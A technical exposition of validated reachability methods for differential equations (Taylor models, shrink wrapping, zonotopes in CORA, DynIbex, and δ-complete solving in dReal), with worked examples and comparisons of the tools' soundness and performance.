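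In the product of the two example models, x²/2 and −x²/2 cancel exactly, which leaves 1 + x. The dropped terms −x³/2 − x⁴/4 and the old remainders make up a new remainder of [−0.295, 0.485]. The model's range is then about [0.01, 2.18], which is wider than the [0.385, 2] that plain interval arithmetic gives. The true range of eˣcos x is [0.385, 1.538]. Neumaier (2002) warns in *Taylor forms* that this can happen on wide domains. On [−0.1, 0.1], the remainder of the same product stays within ±0.001, and the Taylor model gives the tighter range. In general, the remainder of an order-n model shrinks with the (n+1)-th power of the width of the domain.

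### What the polynomial remembers

For differential equations, the starting state is the useful choice of variable. For the oscillator, the model after one step is the rotation formula in a and b, the starting values of x and v, plus tiny remainders. Because the formulas for x and v share a and b, together they describe the tilted square of true states rather than the upright box around it. Sharing variables also reduces the dependency problem, because the program collects all terms in the same variable.

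The polynomial can also describe curved sets. In the system where x stays constant and y' = 1 − x², the model for y after one time unit is 1 − x². For x in [−1, 1], this is exactly the arc whose y-values the mean-value form enclosed in [−1, 3].

### One validated step

A program can first find the polynomial using the Picard operator. It starts from the constant curve z, where z is the starting state, and applies the operator repeatedly, discarding terms above the chosen order. For x' = x², the first application gives z + z²t. The second gives z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. The t² term is then correct, and a third application would correct the t³ term.

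This polynomial is only an approximation. To turn it into an enclosure, the program guesses a remainder and checks that the Picard operator maps the resulting set of curves into itself. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) works through the check for x' = x² with starting states [1, 5/4] and a step of 1/8, the same case that passed the interval test with the box [1, 1.6]. It uses the polynomial r = z + z²t and the guess I = [−1/8, 1/8].

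Consider any continuous curve r + e whose error e(t) stays in I. The equation assigns it the slope

(r + e)² = r² + 2re + e².

On this domain r lies between 1 and 3/2, so 2re lies in [−3/8, 3/8] and e² lies in [0, 1/64]. Their sum lies in [−3/8, 25/64]. The program integrates r² exactly, as a polynomial, and multiplies the interval by t. The Picard operator therefore sends the curve to something in

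r + z³t² + z⁴t³/3 + t·[−3/8, 25/64].

For z up to 5/4 and t up to 1/8, everything after r lies in [−3/64, 21/256], or about [−0.047, 0.082]. This is inside [−0.125, 0.125], so the guess passes.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem now guarantees that, for each z, the operator leaves some curve in the set unchanged. That curve is a solution, and it is the only one because x² is Lipschitz on any bounded range. The check needs neither a separate a priori box nor a separate bound on a truncation term. Makino and Berz list both as advantages of the method.

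At the end of the step, r ranges over [1.125, 1.445]. Adding the guessed remainder gives the enclosure [1, 1.570], while the exact range is [8/7, 40/27], or about [1.143, 1.481]. The program can now replace the guess with the computed image, because the operator leaves the true solution unchanged, so the solution's error must lie in the image too. This tightens the enclosure to [1.078, 1.527], and repeating the calculation with each smaller remainder brings it close to [1.125, 1.497].

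The better polynomial r = z + z²t + z³t² helps more. With it, the much smaller guess [0, 0.01] passes, and its image gives [1.1406, 1.4847]. The order-3 interval step gave [1.1425, 1.4887], so the two methods give about the same overall range. But the Taylor model also relates each starting value to its end value. For z = 1 alone, it gives [1.1406, 1.1495], which is less than 0.01 wide. If one of the variables is a parameter of a plan, such as a launch speed, a single model covers a family of plans and shows how the outcome depends on that parameter.

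The remainder check limits the step, as the box test did. If R is the largest value of r during a step of length h, the operator can turn an error of size u into one of size h(2Ru + u²), so a guess can pass only if 2Rh is less than 1. In this example the longest possible step approaches 4/15 as the order rises, although all the solutions exist until t = 4/5.

### Remainders over many steps

The next step starts from both the polynomial and its remainder. Neher and colleagues integrate u' = v, v' = u² from starting states within 0.05 of u = 1, v = −1, at order 3 with steps of 0.1. After one step the model for u is 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b, where a and b are the starting state's offsets from u = 1 and v = −1, with a remainder about 0.00013 wide. After two steps the remainder is 0.00028 wide. In this naive method each new remainder has to contain the old one, so the remainder cannot shrink, even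 where solutions converge. The program also stores the remainder as an axis-aligned box, which is subject to the wrapping effect.

Makino and Berz's first remedy was shrink wrapping, which removes the remainder by stretching the polynomial until it covers the same states. For example, the model x + [−δ, δ], with x in [−1, 1], has the same range as the polynomial (1 + δ)x with no remainder. Squaring the original model gives a lower bound of −δ(2 + δ), but squaring the stretched polynomial gives the correct lower bound of 0. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) uses this example to show why shrink wrapping can tighten bounds in later steps.

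In several dimensions, the program first multiplies the model by the inverse of its linear part, which leaves a polynomial of the form x + S(x) with S small. Suppose the remainder then lies within ±d, S within ±s, and the partial derivatives of S within ±m. For v variables, Makino and Berz multiply the polynomial by

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)m)(1 − s)).

For the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11, they give typical values of 10⁻⁷ for d and 10⁻⁴ for s and m, so each use enlarges the set by about one part in ten million.

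Bünger showed that the theorem behind this factor is false. Multiplying by q moves every point directly away from the origin, but this does not always move the edge of a curved set outwards along each axis. In one of his examples, the polynomial sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + 0.1(x₁² − x₂²)), and d is 0.005. The polynomial leaves the corner (1, 1) in place, and the remainder can shift it to (0.995, 1.005), which lies just outside the stretched set. Similar counterexamples exist however small the remainder and the nonlinear part are.

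Bünger's correction stretches the box of starting values instead, replacing p(x) with p(qx). In its simplest form, q is 1 + d/(1 − vm), where m must bound the derivatives over the enlarged box and vm must be less than 1. The new polynomial then covers the old model by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The linear part must still have an inverse that does not greatly magnify the remainder, and the nonlinear part must still be small. Bünger's algorithm tries a fallback if any component of q exceeds 1.01.

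Neumaier points out that the first use of shrink wrapping also breaks the link between each final state and the state it started from. Preconditioning keeps this link. The program writes the enclosure as one Taylor model inside another, L(R(a)). The inner model R maps the starting state a to a set of intermediate coordinates, and the outer model L maps those coordinates to the current state. Only L has to go through the next integration step, because the intermediate coordinates are constants in the integral over time.

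After each step, the program replaces L with a simpler map and moves everything else into R. In QR preconditioning, the new L contains only the current centre, the perpendicular directions that Lohner's method would choose, and a scale for each direction. Makino and Berz also tried axes aligned with the direction of motion and its successive derivatives. Specialists in orbits and particle accelerators have long used such axes. Neher and colleagues considered the best choice an open question.

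For preconditioning to be valid, the range of R must lie inside the domain on which L holds. Neher and colleagues illustrate the danger by substituting their model of cos x into their model of eˣ. The cosine reaches 1, but they had computed the remainder of eˣ only for the domain ±0.693. At x = 0 the result is [2.339, 2.662], which excludes the true value e, about 2.718. A preconditioned integrator therefore bounds R after every step and rescales it so that each coordinate fits in [−1, 1]. This loses some accuracy at first. In the example with u and v, the remainder of u after two steps is 2.7 times as wide as without preconditioning, and the benefit appears only after several more steps.

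### Tests against interval methods

Neher and colleagues compared Lohner's program AWA with the Taylor-model integrator in COSY INFINITY on three linear systems, each with three variables. The first system contracts the set of states, the second rotates it and the third does both. Each run started from a box 0.002 wide, and the target end time was t = 100. The table shows which runs gave a tight enclosure. For the others, it shows the time at which the program stopped early or the size of its final interval.

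| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, upright box | tight | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Intervals, slanted box | stopped at 52.6 | tight | stopped at 75.2 |
| Intervals, QR | tight | tight | tight |
| Taylor models, naive | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ |
| Taylor models, shrink wrapping | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | tight | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor models, QR preconditioning | tight | tight | tight |

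Shrink wrapping succeeds and fails on the same systems as the slanted box because both rely on the same linear map. Neher and colleagues expected the naive method to work on pure contraction and could not explain why it failed. On the rotation, QR preconditioning needed 3,546 steps and AWA's QR method needed 449. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their poor choice of settings for COSY.

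Linear systems never bend a set, so the polynomials in Taylor models add little for them. On the nonlinear system u' = v, v' = u², AWA and COSY, both run at order 18, gave similar enclosures at first. AWA's enclosures then grew explosively and the program stopped at t = 3.75, while COSY was still producing useful enclosures at t = 6. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to the curved sets that Taylor models can represent.

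The extra reach can take much more computing time. Bünger reports timings for the asteroid orbit from Ingo Eble's doctoral dissertation. To enclose 5.5 years of the orbit, AWA took about 5 seconds and COSY about 57 minutes, but COSY's enclosure was one-sixth as wide in the first coordinate. AWA broke down after 7.4 years, while COSY reached 23. COSY's runs used the shrink-wrapping method whose theorem Bünger disproved, so they are more useful as evidence of speed and tightness than as proofs about the asteroid. For a small starting set and a short time span, AWA is clearly the better choice. A plan checker that must cover many starting states of a nonlinear system is more likely to need the Taylor model, because AWA may return no enclosure.

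### How much wrapping remains

The first claims for Taylor models went further than these results. Makino and Berz wrote that the polynomial carries the dependence on the starting state through the whole integration, "and hence there is no wrapping effect". In their example with the Volterra predator-prey equations and a starting box 0.1 wide in each direction, their program kept the total error near 10⁻¹⁰ for a full cycle, which AWA could not complete. On the Lorenz system, with a box 0.02 wide, it integrated past t = 5, while AWA broke down at about t = 1.5.

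Neumaier rejected as unfounded the claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping, because it overlooks the remainder. If one step multiplies the state by a matrix A, the polynomial represents this exactly, apart from rounding. But the remainder, kept as an upright box, grows at least as fast as it would under repeated multiplication by |A|, the matrix A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. In Neumaier's first example, a rotation, the remainder grows at least as fast as the upright boxes of the interval method.

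His second example doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another at each step. Its matrix A has rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), and |A| enlarges the remainder tenfold per step. After 15 steps, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ has become an uncertainty of about 1, while a real disturbance of 10⁻¹⁵ would still have an effect below 10⁻⁹. This matrix describes the motion near an unstable equilibrium of a nonlinear system, so the difficulty also arises in nonlinear problems.

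Neumaier also argued that the extra computation is worthwhile mainly where large terms cancel or where the equation bends the set. He objected that nobody could check the published asteroid integration without fuller documentation of the method, though he noted that lectures in 2002 had since supplied much of the missing detail. Bünger's counterexamples, published fifteen years after the review, suggest that Neumaier was right to ask for fuller documentation.

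Makino and Berz address several of these points in later slides, though not as a direct reply. They argue that results for purely linear systems are often a poor guide to nonlinear ones, where representing the set accurately is the harder problem. They also list the limits of shrink wrapping, and describe preconditioning and "blunting" (pulling nearly parallel directions apart) as ways to handle a badly conditioned linear part. They tested these methods on 1,000 random two-by-two matrices, sorted by eigenvalues. The claim of no wrapping still fails, because small errors in a nonlinear system approximately follow its linearized equations. But the practical objection is much weaker once a program adds QR preconditioning, which kept the enclosures tight in all three of Neher and colleagues' linear tests.

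### Flow* and its relatives

Flow* applies these methods to safety questions. Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan released it in 2013 as a C++ program for nonlinear continuous and hybrid systems. The user supplies the equations, a set of starting states, a time horizon and, optionally, a set of unsafe states. For a hybrid system, the user also describes the modes and jumps. Qian and Platzer note that Flow* uses preconditioned Taylor models, which are necessary for tight enclosures.

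The main settings the user chooses are the step length, the order of the Taylor models, the type of preconditioning, a first guess for the remainder and a cutoff for small coefficients. The program moves terms with coefficients below the cutoff into the remainder. This keeps the polynomials short, which matters because the number of possible terms grows quickly with the order and the number of variables.

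The user can make either the step or the order adaptive and gives a smallest and largest value for it. If the remainder check fails, Flow* shortens the step or raises the order and tries again. If the check still fails at the limit, Flow* stops without completing the flowpipe. The guess has to suit the step. In the example with x' = x² and r = z + z²t, a guess of ±0.05 fails at a step of 1/8 and one of ±0.06 passes. Setting the guess too low forces short steps or high orders, while setting it too high allows larger errors in each step.

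Flow* outputs a flowpipe with one Taylor model per step. Each model keeps time as a variable, so it covers the whole step. For plotting, Flow* encloses each model in a simpler shape, such as a box or an octagon. These shapes can look much looser than the enclosures it carries forward.

Chen later reworked Flow* as a library that other verification tools can call. In 2026, Qian and Platzer still counted it as state of the art, along with Ariadne and JuliaReach, but they also found soundness bugs in two implementations of Taylor-model reachability.

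JuliaReach, written in Julia, lets the user set separate polynomial orders for time and the starting state. A high order in time allows long steps, while a low order in the starting state keeps the polynomials small. COSY's developers used a similar weighting. With order 17 in time, five variables and order 3 in the starting state, COSY stores at most 308 coefficients, compared with 216 numbers for AWA, which keeps only first-order dependence on the starting state. JuliaReach can also convert its Taylor models to zonotopes, symmetric sets with flat sides that are easier to intersect with other sets.

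Ariadne, a C++ library for hybrid systems, represents a set of states as the image of a box under a Taylor model, and can attach constraints that remove part of the box. It can also handle remainders by reconditioning, which replaces a remainder interval with a new variable in the polynomial. Later steps then track that error in the same way as the starting state. Each new variable makes the polynomials longer, so Ariadne must merge or drop some variables from time to time. Reconditioning resembles Kühn's zonotope techniques, which Neumaier considered the most promising remedy for wrapping.

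TERA is a newer and smaller project. Iraky and Sogokon (2026) describe it in *TERA* as the first free framework of this kind written entirely for Python. It relies on the SageMath algebra system and a library that rounds correctly at any chosen precision. TERA builds its flowpipes by the method in Chen's doctoral thesis and uses shrink wrapping as refined by Bünger. It took 13 seconds to enclose the states that a seven-variable biochemical model reaches over 20 time units from a small starting box. Iraky and Sogokon give no timings for other tools on the same machine.

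TERA also handles systems with random disturbances. A guaranteed enclosure may not exist for these systems because Gaussian noise is unbounded. TERA therefore computes an ordinary flowpipe for the system without noise and widens it by a bound that the random deviation exceeds only with a small chosen probability. For a damped spring under random forcing, Iraky and Sogokon set this probability to 0.1%, and all 2,000 simulated paths stayed inside the widened flowpipe. A "safe" verdict from this flowpipe is weaker than one from an ordinary flowpipe because the system has up to a 0.1% chance of leaving the enclosure.

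## How does CORA compute reachable sets with zonotopes?

Taylor models require a lot of computation when there are many variables. CORA (Continuous Reachability Analyzer), a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, has a basic method for nonlinear equations that requires less. For each short step, it replaces the equation with a linear one and treats the difference as a bounded disturbance. It uses zonotopes to represent the sets it carries from step to step.

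### Sets built from line segments

A zonotope consists of all the points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ,

where each number βᵢ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators. In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon, provided no two are parallel. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. The slanted boxes in Lohner's method are zonotopes with one generator per state variable, and CAPD's doubletons have two per variable.

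CORA applies a matrix M to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by M. It forms a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another, by adding the two centres and joining the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, and they take little computation because CORA never has to list corners. A box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners but only 100 generators.

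For a linear equation x' = Ax, the solution starting from x reaches e^(Ah)·x after time h. The matrix exponential e^(Ah) is the sum I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + …, and CORA adds up the first few terms and bounds the rest. For the oscillator, this matrix is a rotation, so a zonotope rotates with the solutions and no wrapping occurs. In *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed zonotope enclosures for linear systems with up to 100 variables within a few seconds.

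The lists of generators get longer, however. If each step adds an error box to a two-variable system, a zonotope that started with 2 generators has 2,002 after a thousand steps. CORA therefore lets the user cap the order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables. Above the cap, its default method, named after Antoine Girard, replaces generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis with a box that contains their sum. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) span a small tilted square, and the upright box around it has twice the area. Replacing generators with boxes brings back the wrapping effect, but the method chooses the generators for which this enlarges the set least.

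### One step of conservative linearization

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss extended this approach to nonlinear equations in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. An example is the system u' = v, v' = u² from the Taylor-model tests. As in those tests, u starts within 0.05 of 1, v starts within 0.05 of −1, and the step is 0.1. The starting zonotope has centre (1, −1) and generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05).

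The program first chooses a point at which to linearize. The best choice is the centre of the states visited during the step, which it does not know yet, so it moves the starting centre along its slope for half a step. The slope at (1, −1) is (−1, 1), which gives the point (0.95, −0.95). Around this point,

u² = 0.9025 + 1.9(u − 0.95) + (u − 0.95)².

The first two terms give the linear equation v' = 1.9u − 0.9025. The last term is the Lagrange remainder, the exact difference between the nonlinear equation and the linear one.

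Next, the program uses the linear equation to move the zonotope forward in time. The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (1.9, 0), and e^(0.1A) has rows (1.0095, 0.1003) and (0.1906, 1.0095). The centre moves to (0.9047, −0.9094), and the generators become (0.0505, 0.0095) and (0.0050, 0.0505). To cover the time in between, the program encloses the convex hull of the first and last sets and enlarges the result.

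CORA now has to bound the remainder over the whole step. The remainder depends on the states visited during the step, and those states depend on the remainder, so the program guesses a bound and tests it. Suppose it guesses that the remainder stays within ±0.005. With a disturbance of that size, u runs from about 0.848 to 1.051 during the step, so it stays within 0.1023 of 0.95. The remainder can then be as large as 0.1023², or about 0.0105, which is larger than the guess, so the program rejects it. A second guess of ±0.011 hardly changes the range of u. The computed bound is still about 0.0105, which is within the guess, so the program accepts it.

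As with the remainder check for Taylor models, a fixed-point argument then guarantees that the true solutions obey the bound.

Finally, the program adds the effect of the remainder, using the tighter value of 0.0105. The disturbance acts on v', so over the step it can change v by at most 0.00105 and u by about 0.00005. These become two more generators. The final enclosure gives v between −0.9706 and −0.8483, while the true range is −0.9692 to −0.8490. Part of the excess is avoidable, because the method bounds only the size of the remainder and so allows for negative values, although a square is never negative.

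For a general equation, the bound on the remainder in component i is

½·γᵀ·|Jᵢ|·γ,

where |Jᵢ| contains the largest absolute values of the second derivatives of fᵢ over the visited states. The vector γ gives the greatest distance of those states from the linearization point in each coordinate. The program computes |Jᵢ| by interval arithmetic.

### Splitting and curved sets

Because γ appears twice, the remainder grows roughly with the square of the size of the set. If the starting box in the example were ten times as wide, the bound would rise from 0.0105 to about 0.37. A program can reduce the remainder by splitting the zonotope into two copies, each with one generator g halved, with centres at c − g/2 and c + g/2. Splitting the wide box along u reduces the bound to about 0.12 in each half, while splitting it along v leaves about 0.35 in the worse half. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss have the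 program try every generator and keep the split that reduces the remainder most.

Splitting works less well when a zonotope has many generators. The two halves overlap in the whole zonotope formed by the generators other than g, so the program may have to reduce the order first and accept a looser set. Each split also adds another set to carry through later steps. The original method split as soon as a remainder exceeded a limit set by the user. According to the flowchart in CORA's v2026 *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, the current version first enlarges its guess and splits only if several enlargements fail. By default, CORA sets no upper limit on the error, which turns splitting off.

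The original version took 76 seconds on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test, and discarded sets that earlier ones covered. After one cycle the enclosure lay inside the starting set, so the flowpipe also covers all later times, ignoring rounding errors.

A zonotope also cannot match the shape of a curved set. In the earlier example, y' = 1 − x² with x constant in [−1, 1], the set ends as an arc with y between 0 and 1. Linearizing at x = 0 gives y' = 1 with a remainder of up to ±1, so the zonotope covers every y from 0 to 2.

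A polynomial zonotope can represent the arc exactly, as

(0, 1) + α·(1, 0) + α²·(0, −1), with α between −1 and 1.

A polynomial zonotope multiplies its dependent generators by products of powers of shared factors α₁, α₂ and so on. Each independent generator has its own factor, as in an ordinary zonotope. The dependent part corresponds to the polynomial in a Taylor model, and the independent part corresponds to the remainder. CORA labels the shared factors, so a user can trace which starting states lead to which final states.

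For strongly nonlinear systems, Althoff and colleagues recommend in the CORA manual combining polynomial zonotopes with a second- or higher-degree approximation of the equation. For v' = u², a quadratic approximation leaves no Lagrange remainder, but CORA must still bound how u² changes during the step. However, when checking safety, CORA has only approximate tests for whether a polynomial zonotope lies inside another set, so a curved enclosure that lies inside the set may still fail the test.

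### Inputs and disturbances

Many systems also have uncertain inputs, such as wind or sensor noise. The user gives a set W of possible values, and the input may vary in any way within W. CORA linearizes the equation in both the state and the input, which adds a term B·w to the linear equation. At each step it computes the set of changes that the input can cause and adds it to the reachable set by a Minkowski sum.

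Whether the input may vary over time affects which states are reachable. Suppose an oscillator starts at rest at x = 0 under a force of at most 0.1. A constant force never pushes it further than 0.2 from the origin. If the force reverses at each turning point, the oscillator swings out to 0.2, then 0.4 on the other side, then 0.6, growing without limit. A proof that covers only constant forces would not cover these larger swings, which an optimizer that controlled the force could easily find.

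*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on a ten-variable model of a car in traffic whose disturbances may change at any time. CORA handled the varying disturbances, using steps of 0.005 and a maximum order of 20, or 200 generators. JuliaReach does not support varying disturbances, so its team treated each one as an unknown constant. The report lists "yes" for verification for both tools, but JuliaReach's result is weaker because it covers only constant disturbances.

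Uncertain parameters, such as friction coefficients, can enter the linear equation as matrices with interval entries. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss found that, for a chain of 30 water tanks, making the outflow coefficients uncertain raised the running time only from 704 to 796 seconds.

### What automatic tuning guarantees

A CORA user may have to choose the step length, the maximum order, the degree of the approximation and several internal limits. Althoff and colleagues warn in the manual that poor choices can make the enclosure unacceptably loose, even when good settings would work.

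For linear systems, the algorithm in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations*, by Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, chooses all of these settings itself. The user specifies a maximum Hausdorff distance ε between the enclosure and the exact reachable set, and the algorithm keeps the error within this limit. Every point of the enclosure then lies within ε of a state the system can reach, so if the enclosure touches a forbidden region, some reachable state comes within ε of that region.

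An inner approximation contains only reachable states, so if it intersects the forbidden region, the system is unsafe. An enclosure alone can rarely prove that a system is unsafe. CORA can compute inner approximations for nonlinear systems too.

For nonlinear systems, the tuning has no comparable accuracy guarantee. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) adjusts every setting during the run and reports very tight enclosures on many benchmarks. A follow-up by Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, studies how the linearization error depends on the step length. It also limits each zonotope reduction by the Hausdorff distance between the sets before and after. This controls the error of a single reduction, but later steps can magnify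 that error. The paper notes that no algorithm for nonlinear systems avoids wrapping entirely.

The automation also requires some expert input. For a stiff chemical reaction in the 2026 competition, the CORA team used adaptive tuning but set one internal parameter by hand for each of the three versions to get close to the required precision.

### Rounding errors and the word "rigorous"

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic. In *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*, Althoff and Grebenyuk state that CORA "does not consider rounding errors of floating point numbers", and that its new interval arithmetic ignores them too. Earlier versions used INTLAB, an interval library that accounts for rounding, but it had become commercial. They explain that rounding is hard to control for functions such as sine and the exponential, because a program cannot know in advance how many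 digits it needs to round the last one correctly. This does not explain why CORA also ignores rounding in sums and products, which ordinary processors can already round outward.

CORA probably still lacks rigorous control of rounding errors. According to their entries in the 2026 competition report, Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach rigorously control numerical errors, but CORA's entry contains no such claim. CORA's test for whether one set contains another also takes a tolerance to offset floating-point errors. A larger tolerance makes the test more likely to accept points near the boundary, whereas outward rounding would make it reject doubtful cases.

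By the strict definition, CORA's algorithms are sound but its computed verdicts are not, because a "safe" verdict is a proof only if rounding errors did not affect it. They usually don't. In the worked example, the linearization error widened v by about 0.001 on each side, while the rounding error in each operation is around 10⁻¹⁶. The risk is greatest when the enclosure has almost no slack, as with a linear system that has no disturbance and a single starting state. If that system is unstable, a rounding error can grow large enough to affect the verdict, and the enclosure is not guaranteed to cover it. Requiring a clear gap between the flowpipe and the forbidden states makes this less likely, but does not make the verdict a proof.

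### Runge–Kutta steps in DynIbex

DynIbex, a C++ library by Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, also computes with zonotopes but accounts for rounding. It takes a Runge-Kutta step on the original equation, as an ordinary solver would, and adds an interval that contains the truncation error. CORA instead bounds the error in the equation and then solves a linear system.

A method of order p agrees with the Taylor expansion of the true solution up to the term in hᵖ. The truncation error is therefore the difference between two remainders, one for the true solution and one for the formula. Both remainders are combinations of f and its derivatives multiplied by hᵖ⁺¹, and DynIbex bounds them over an a priori enclosure that it finds with the Picard test. According to Alexandre dit Sandretto, computing these combinations directly has a complexity of order nᵖ⁺¹ for n variables, compared with n(p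 + 1)^(5/2) using automatic differentiation. For ten variables and a fourth-order method, these are 100,000 and about 560, ignoring constant factors.

DynIbex computes the step in affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + …, where every noise symbol εᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. Quantities that depend on the same uncertainty share a symbol, so x − x is exactly 0. The state variables written in this form together describe a zonotope, and the coefficients of each symbol form one generator.

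Multiplication produces products of symbols, which the program replaces with one new symbol whose coefficient is large enough to cover them. For x in [0, 1], written as 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, the product x(1 − x) becomes 0.25 + 0.25ε₂. This gives the range [0, 0.5], while interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] and the true range is [0, 0.25].

A program must also bound its rounding errors and put them into a new symbol, because rounding the coefficients of a shared symbol outward would change how the quantities depend on each other. This adds symbols with every operation, so DynIbex, like CORA, needs a cap on their number. Its team set the cap at 200 for the traffic model.

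## What does dReal prove when it answers a question about trajectories?

CORA, Flow* and DynIbex compute an enclosure first and compare it with the forbidden states afterwards. With dReal, a solver from Carnegie Mellon University, the user writes the whole question as a logical formula. Gao (2014), in *Descriptive Control Theory*, gives the pattern for a process x' = f(x, t) that starts at 0. The process reaches 1 if there are numbers x₀, t and x₁ that satisfy

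x₀ = 0,  x₁ = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), s) ds,  x₁ = 1.

dReal searches for such numbers. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, and if the last condition describes a forbidden state, the system is safe. Programs of this kind are called SMT solvers, short for satisfiability modulo theories.

### Why exact answers are impossible

Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. No program can do this if the statements may also contain the sine function. A formula with sine can define π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is 0. Since sin(πn) = 0 exactly when n is an integer, it can also express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can decide this for every polynomial. Differential equations lead to the same difficulty, because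 the oscillator x' = v, v' = −x follows x = sin t if it starts at x = 0, v = 1.

This argument fails if every variable is confined to a bounded interval, because only finitely many integers remain. But a program can compute the end of a trajectory only to finitely many digits, so it can't tell whether a value whose first thousand digits are zeros is exactly zero. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, prove that the problem, which is undecidable in general, becomes decidable if the variables are bounded and the answer may be off by a small tolerance δ.

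### Loosening a formula by δ

The tolerance δ defines a weaker version of a formula, called its δ-weakening. Suppose every condition has the form u > 0 or u ≥ 0, where u is an expression in the variables. The δ-weakening replaces these with u > −δ and u ≥ −δ. An equation u = 0 becomes |u| ≤ δ. The ranges of the variables do not change.

A δ-complete procedure always correctly returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that its δ-weakening has one. Every solution of the original also solves the weakening, so a formula with a solution always gets the answer "δ-satisfiable". If even the weakening has no solution, the answer must be "unsatisfiable". If only the weakening has a solution, either answer is correct. For example, x² + 0.0005 = 0 has no real solution, but x = 0 satisfies the weakening |x² + 0.0005| ≤ 0.001,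 so with δ = 0.001 a solver may return either answer.

If dReal answers "unsatisfiable", the user's formula therefore has no solution, whatever the value of δ. "δ-satisfiable" means only that the loosened formula has a solution, and that formula may describe a slightly different system from the one the user wrote.

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proves decidability with a grid. For a single equation g(z) = 0 on a bounded box, the program chooses a grid so fine that g changes by less than δ/4 between any point and its nearest grid point, and computes g at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, then |g| is below 5δ/8 at that point, so the weakening has a solution. If every computed value is at least δ/2 in absolute value, then |g| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and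 more than 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 everywhere else, so the original equation has no solution. The box has to be bounded to make the grid finite, and δ has to be positive to allow for the errors.

The same argument gives a complexity bound, because a program that guessed the right grid point could check it quickly. For formulas with exponentials and sines, Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, like the satisfiability of ordinary logical formulas. With Lipschitz differential equations, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time. It can be as hard as any problem in that class even for a single equation y' = g(t, y) over one unit of time, with g easy to compute. The problem remains in PSPACE when formulas use "for all" as well as "there exists", provided all the variables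 are bounded.

Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, concludes that nonlinear formulas are "just polynomially harder" than ordinary satisfiability. This fits formulas with exponentials and sines, but for differential equations it would require NP to equal PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. The complexity bounds also assume a fixed list of differential equations, so they do not show how complexity grows with the number of state variables.

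### Branch and prune

dReal uses interval constraint propagation, which discards whole boxes of values at once. Checking every point on a grid would be impractical, because six variables between 0 and 1 at a spacing of 0.001 give about 10¹⁸ points.

The search starts with a box that contains the full range of every variable. The program then prunes the box, using one constraint at a time to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution. Suppose x = y², with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were in [2, 4], y² would be at least 4, but x is at most 2, so the program shrinks the range of y to [0, 2]. Further pruning brings it close to [1, 1.414]. When pruning no longer helps, the program splits the box in two and continues with each half.

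dReal answers "unsatisfiable" if every box ends up empty. It stops and answers "δ-satisfiable" when it finds a box that pruning cannot empty and on which the computed interval for each constraint is narrower than δ. For an equation u = 0, that interval still contains zero, so every point in the box satisfies |u| ≤ δ. If the formula contains alternatives joined by "or", a standard logical solver chooses which ones to try, and interval constraint propagation checks each choice.

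Gao and colleagues prove that this search is δ-complete, for a small enough final box, exactly when pruning meets three conditions. Pruning must never enlarge a box, never discard a true solution, and never return a non-empty box that interval arithmetic already rules out. An "unsatisfiable" answer is correct as long as pruning never discards a true solution. The other two conditions ensure that the search ends and that "δ-satisfiable" answers are correct. Zufferey notes that dReal's interval arithmetic, unlike CORA's, accounts for rounding errors.

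### Pruning with a differential equation

A differential equation links the starting state, the duration and the final state, so ranges for any two of them restrict the third. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2019) uses this to define three pruning operations, and dReal gets the enclosures these operations need from CAPD.

Suppose x' = −x, the starting value lies between 1 and 4, and the question is whether x can fall to 0.5 or below within one time unit. Forward pruning encloses every value that x can take during that time in [0.368, 4]. Intersecting this interval with the target range [0, 0.5] leaves [0.368, 0.5] for the final value.

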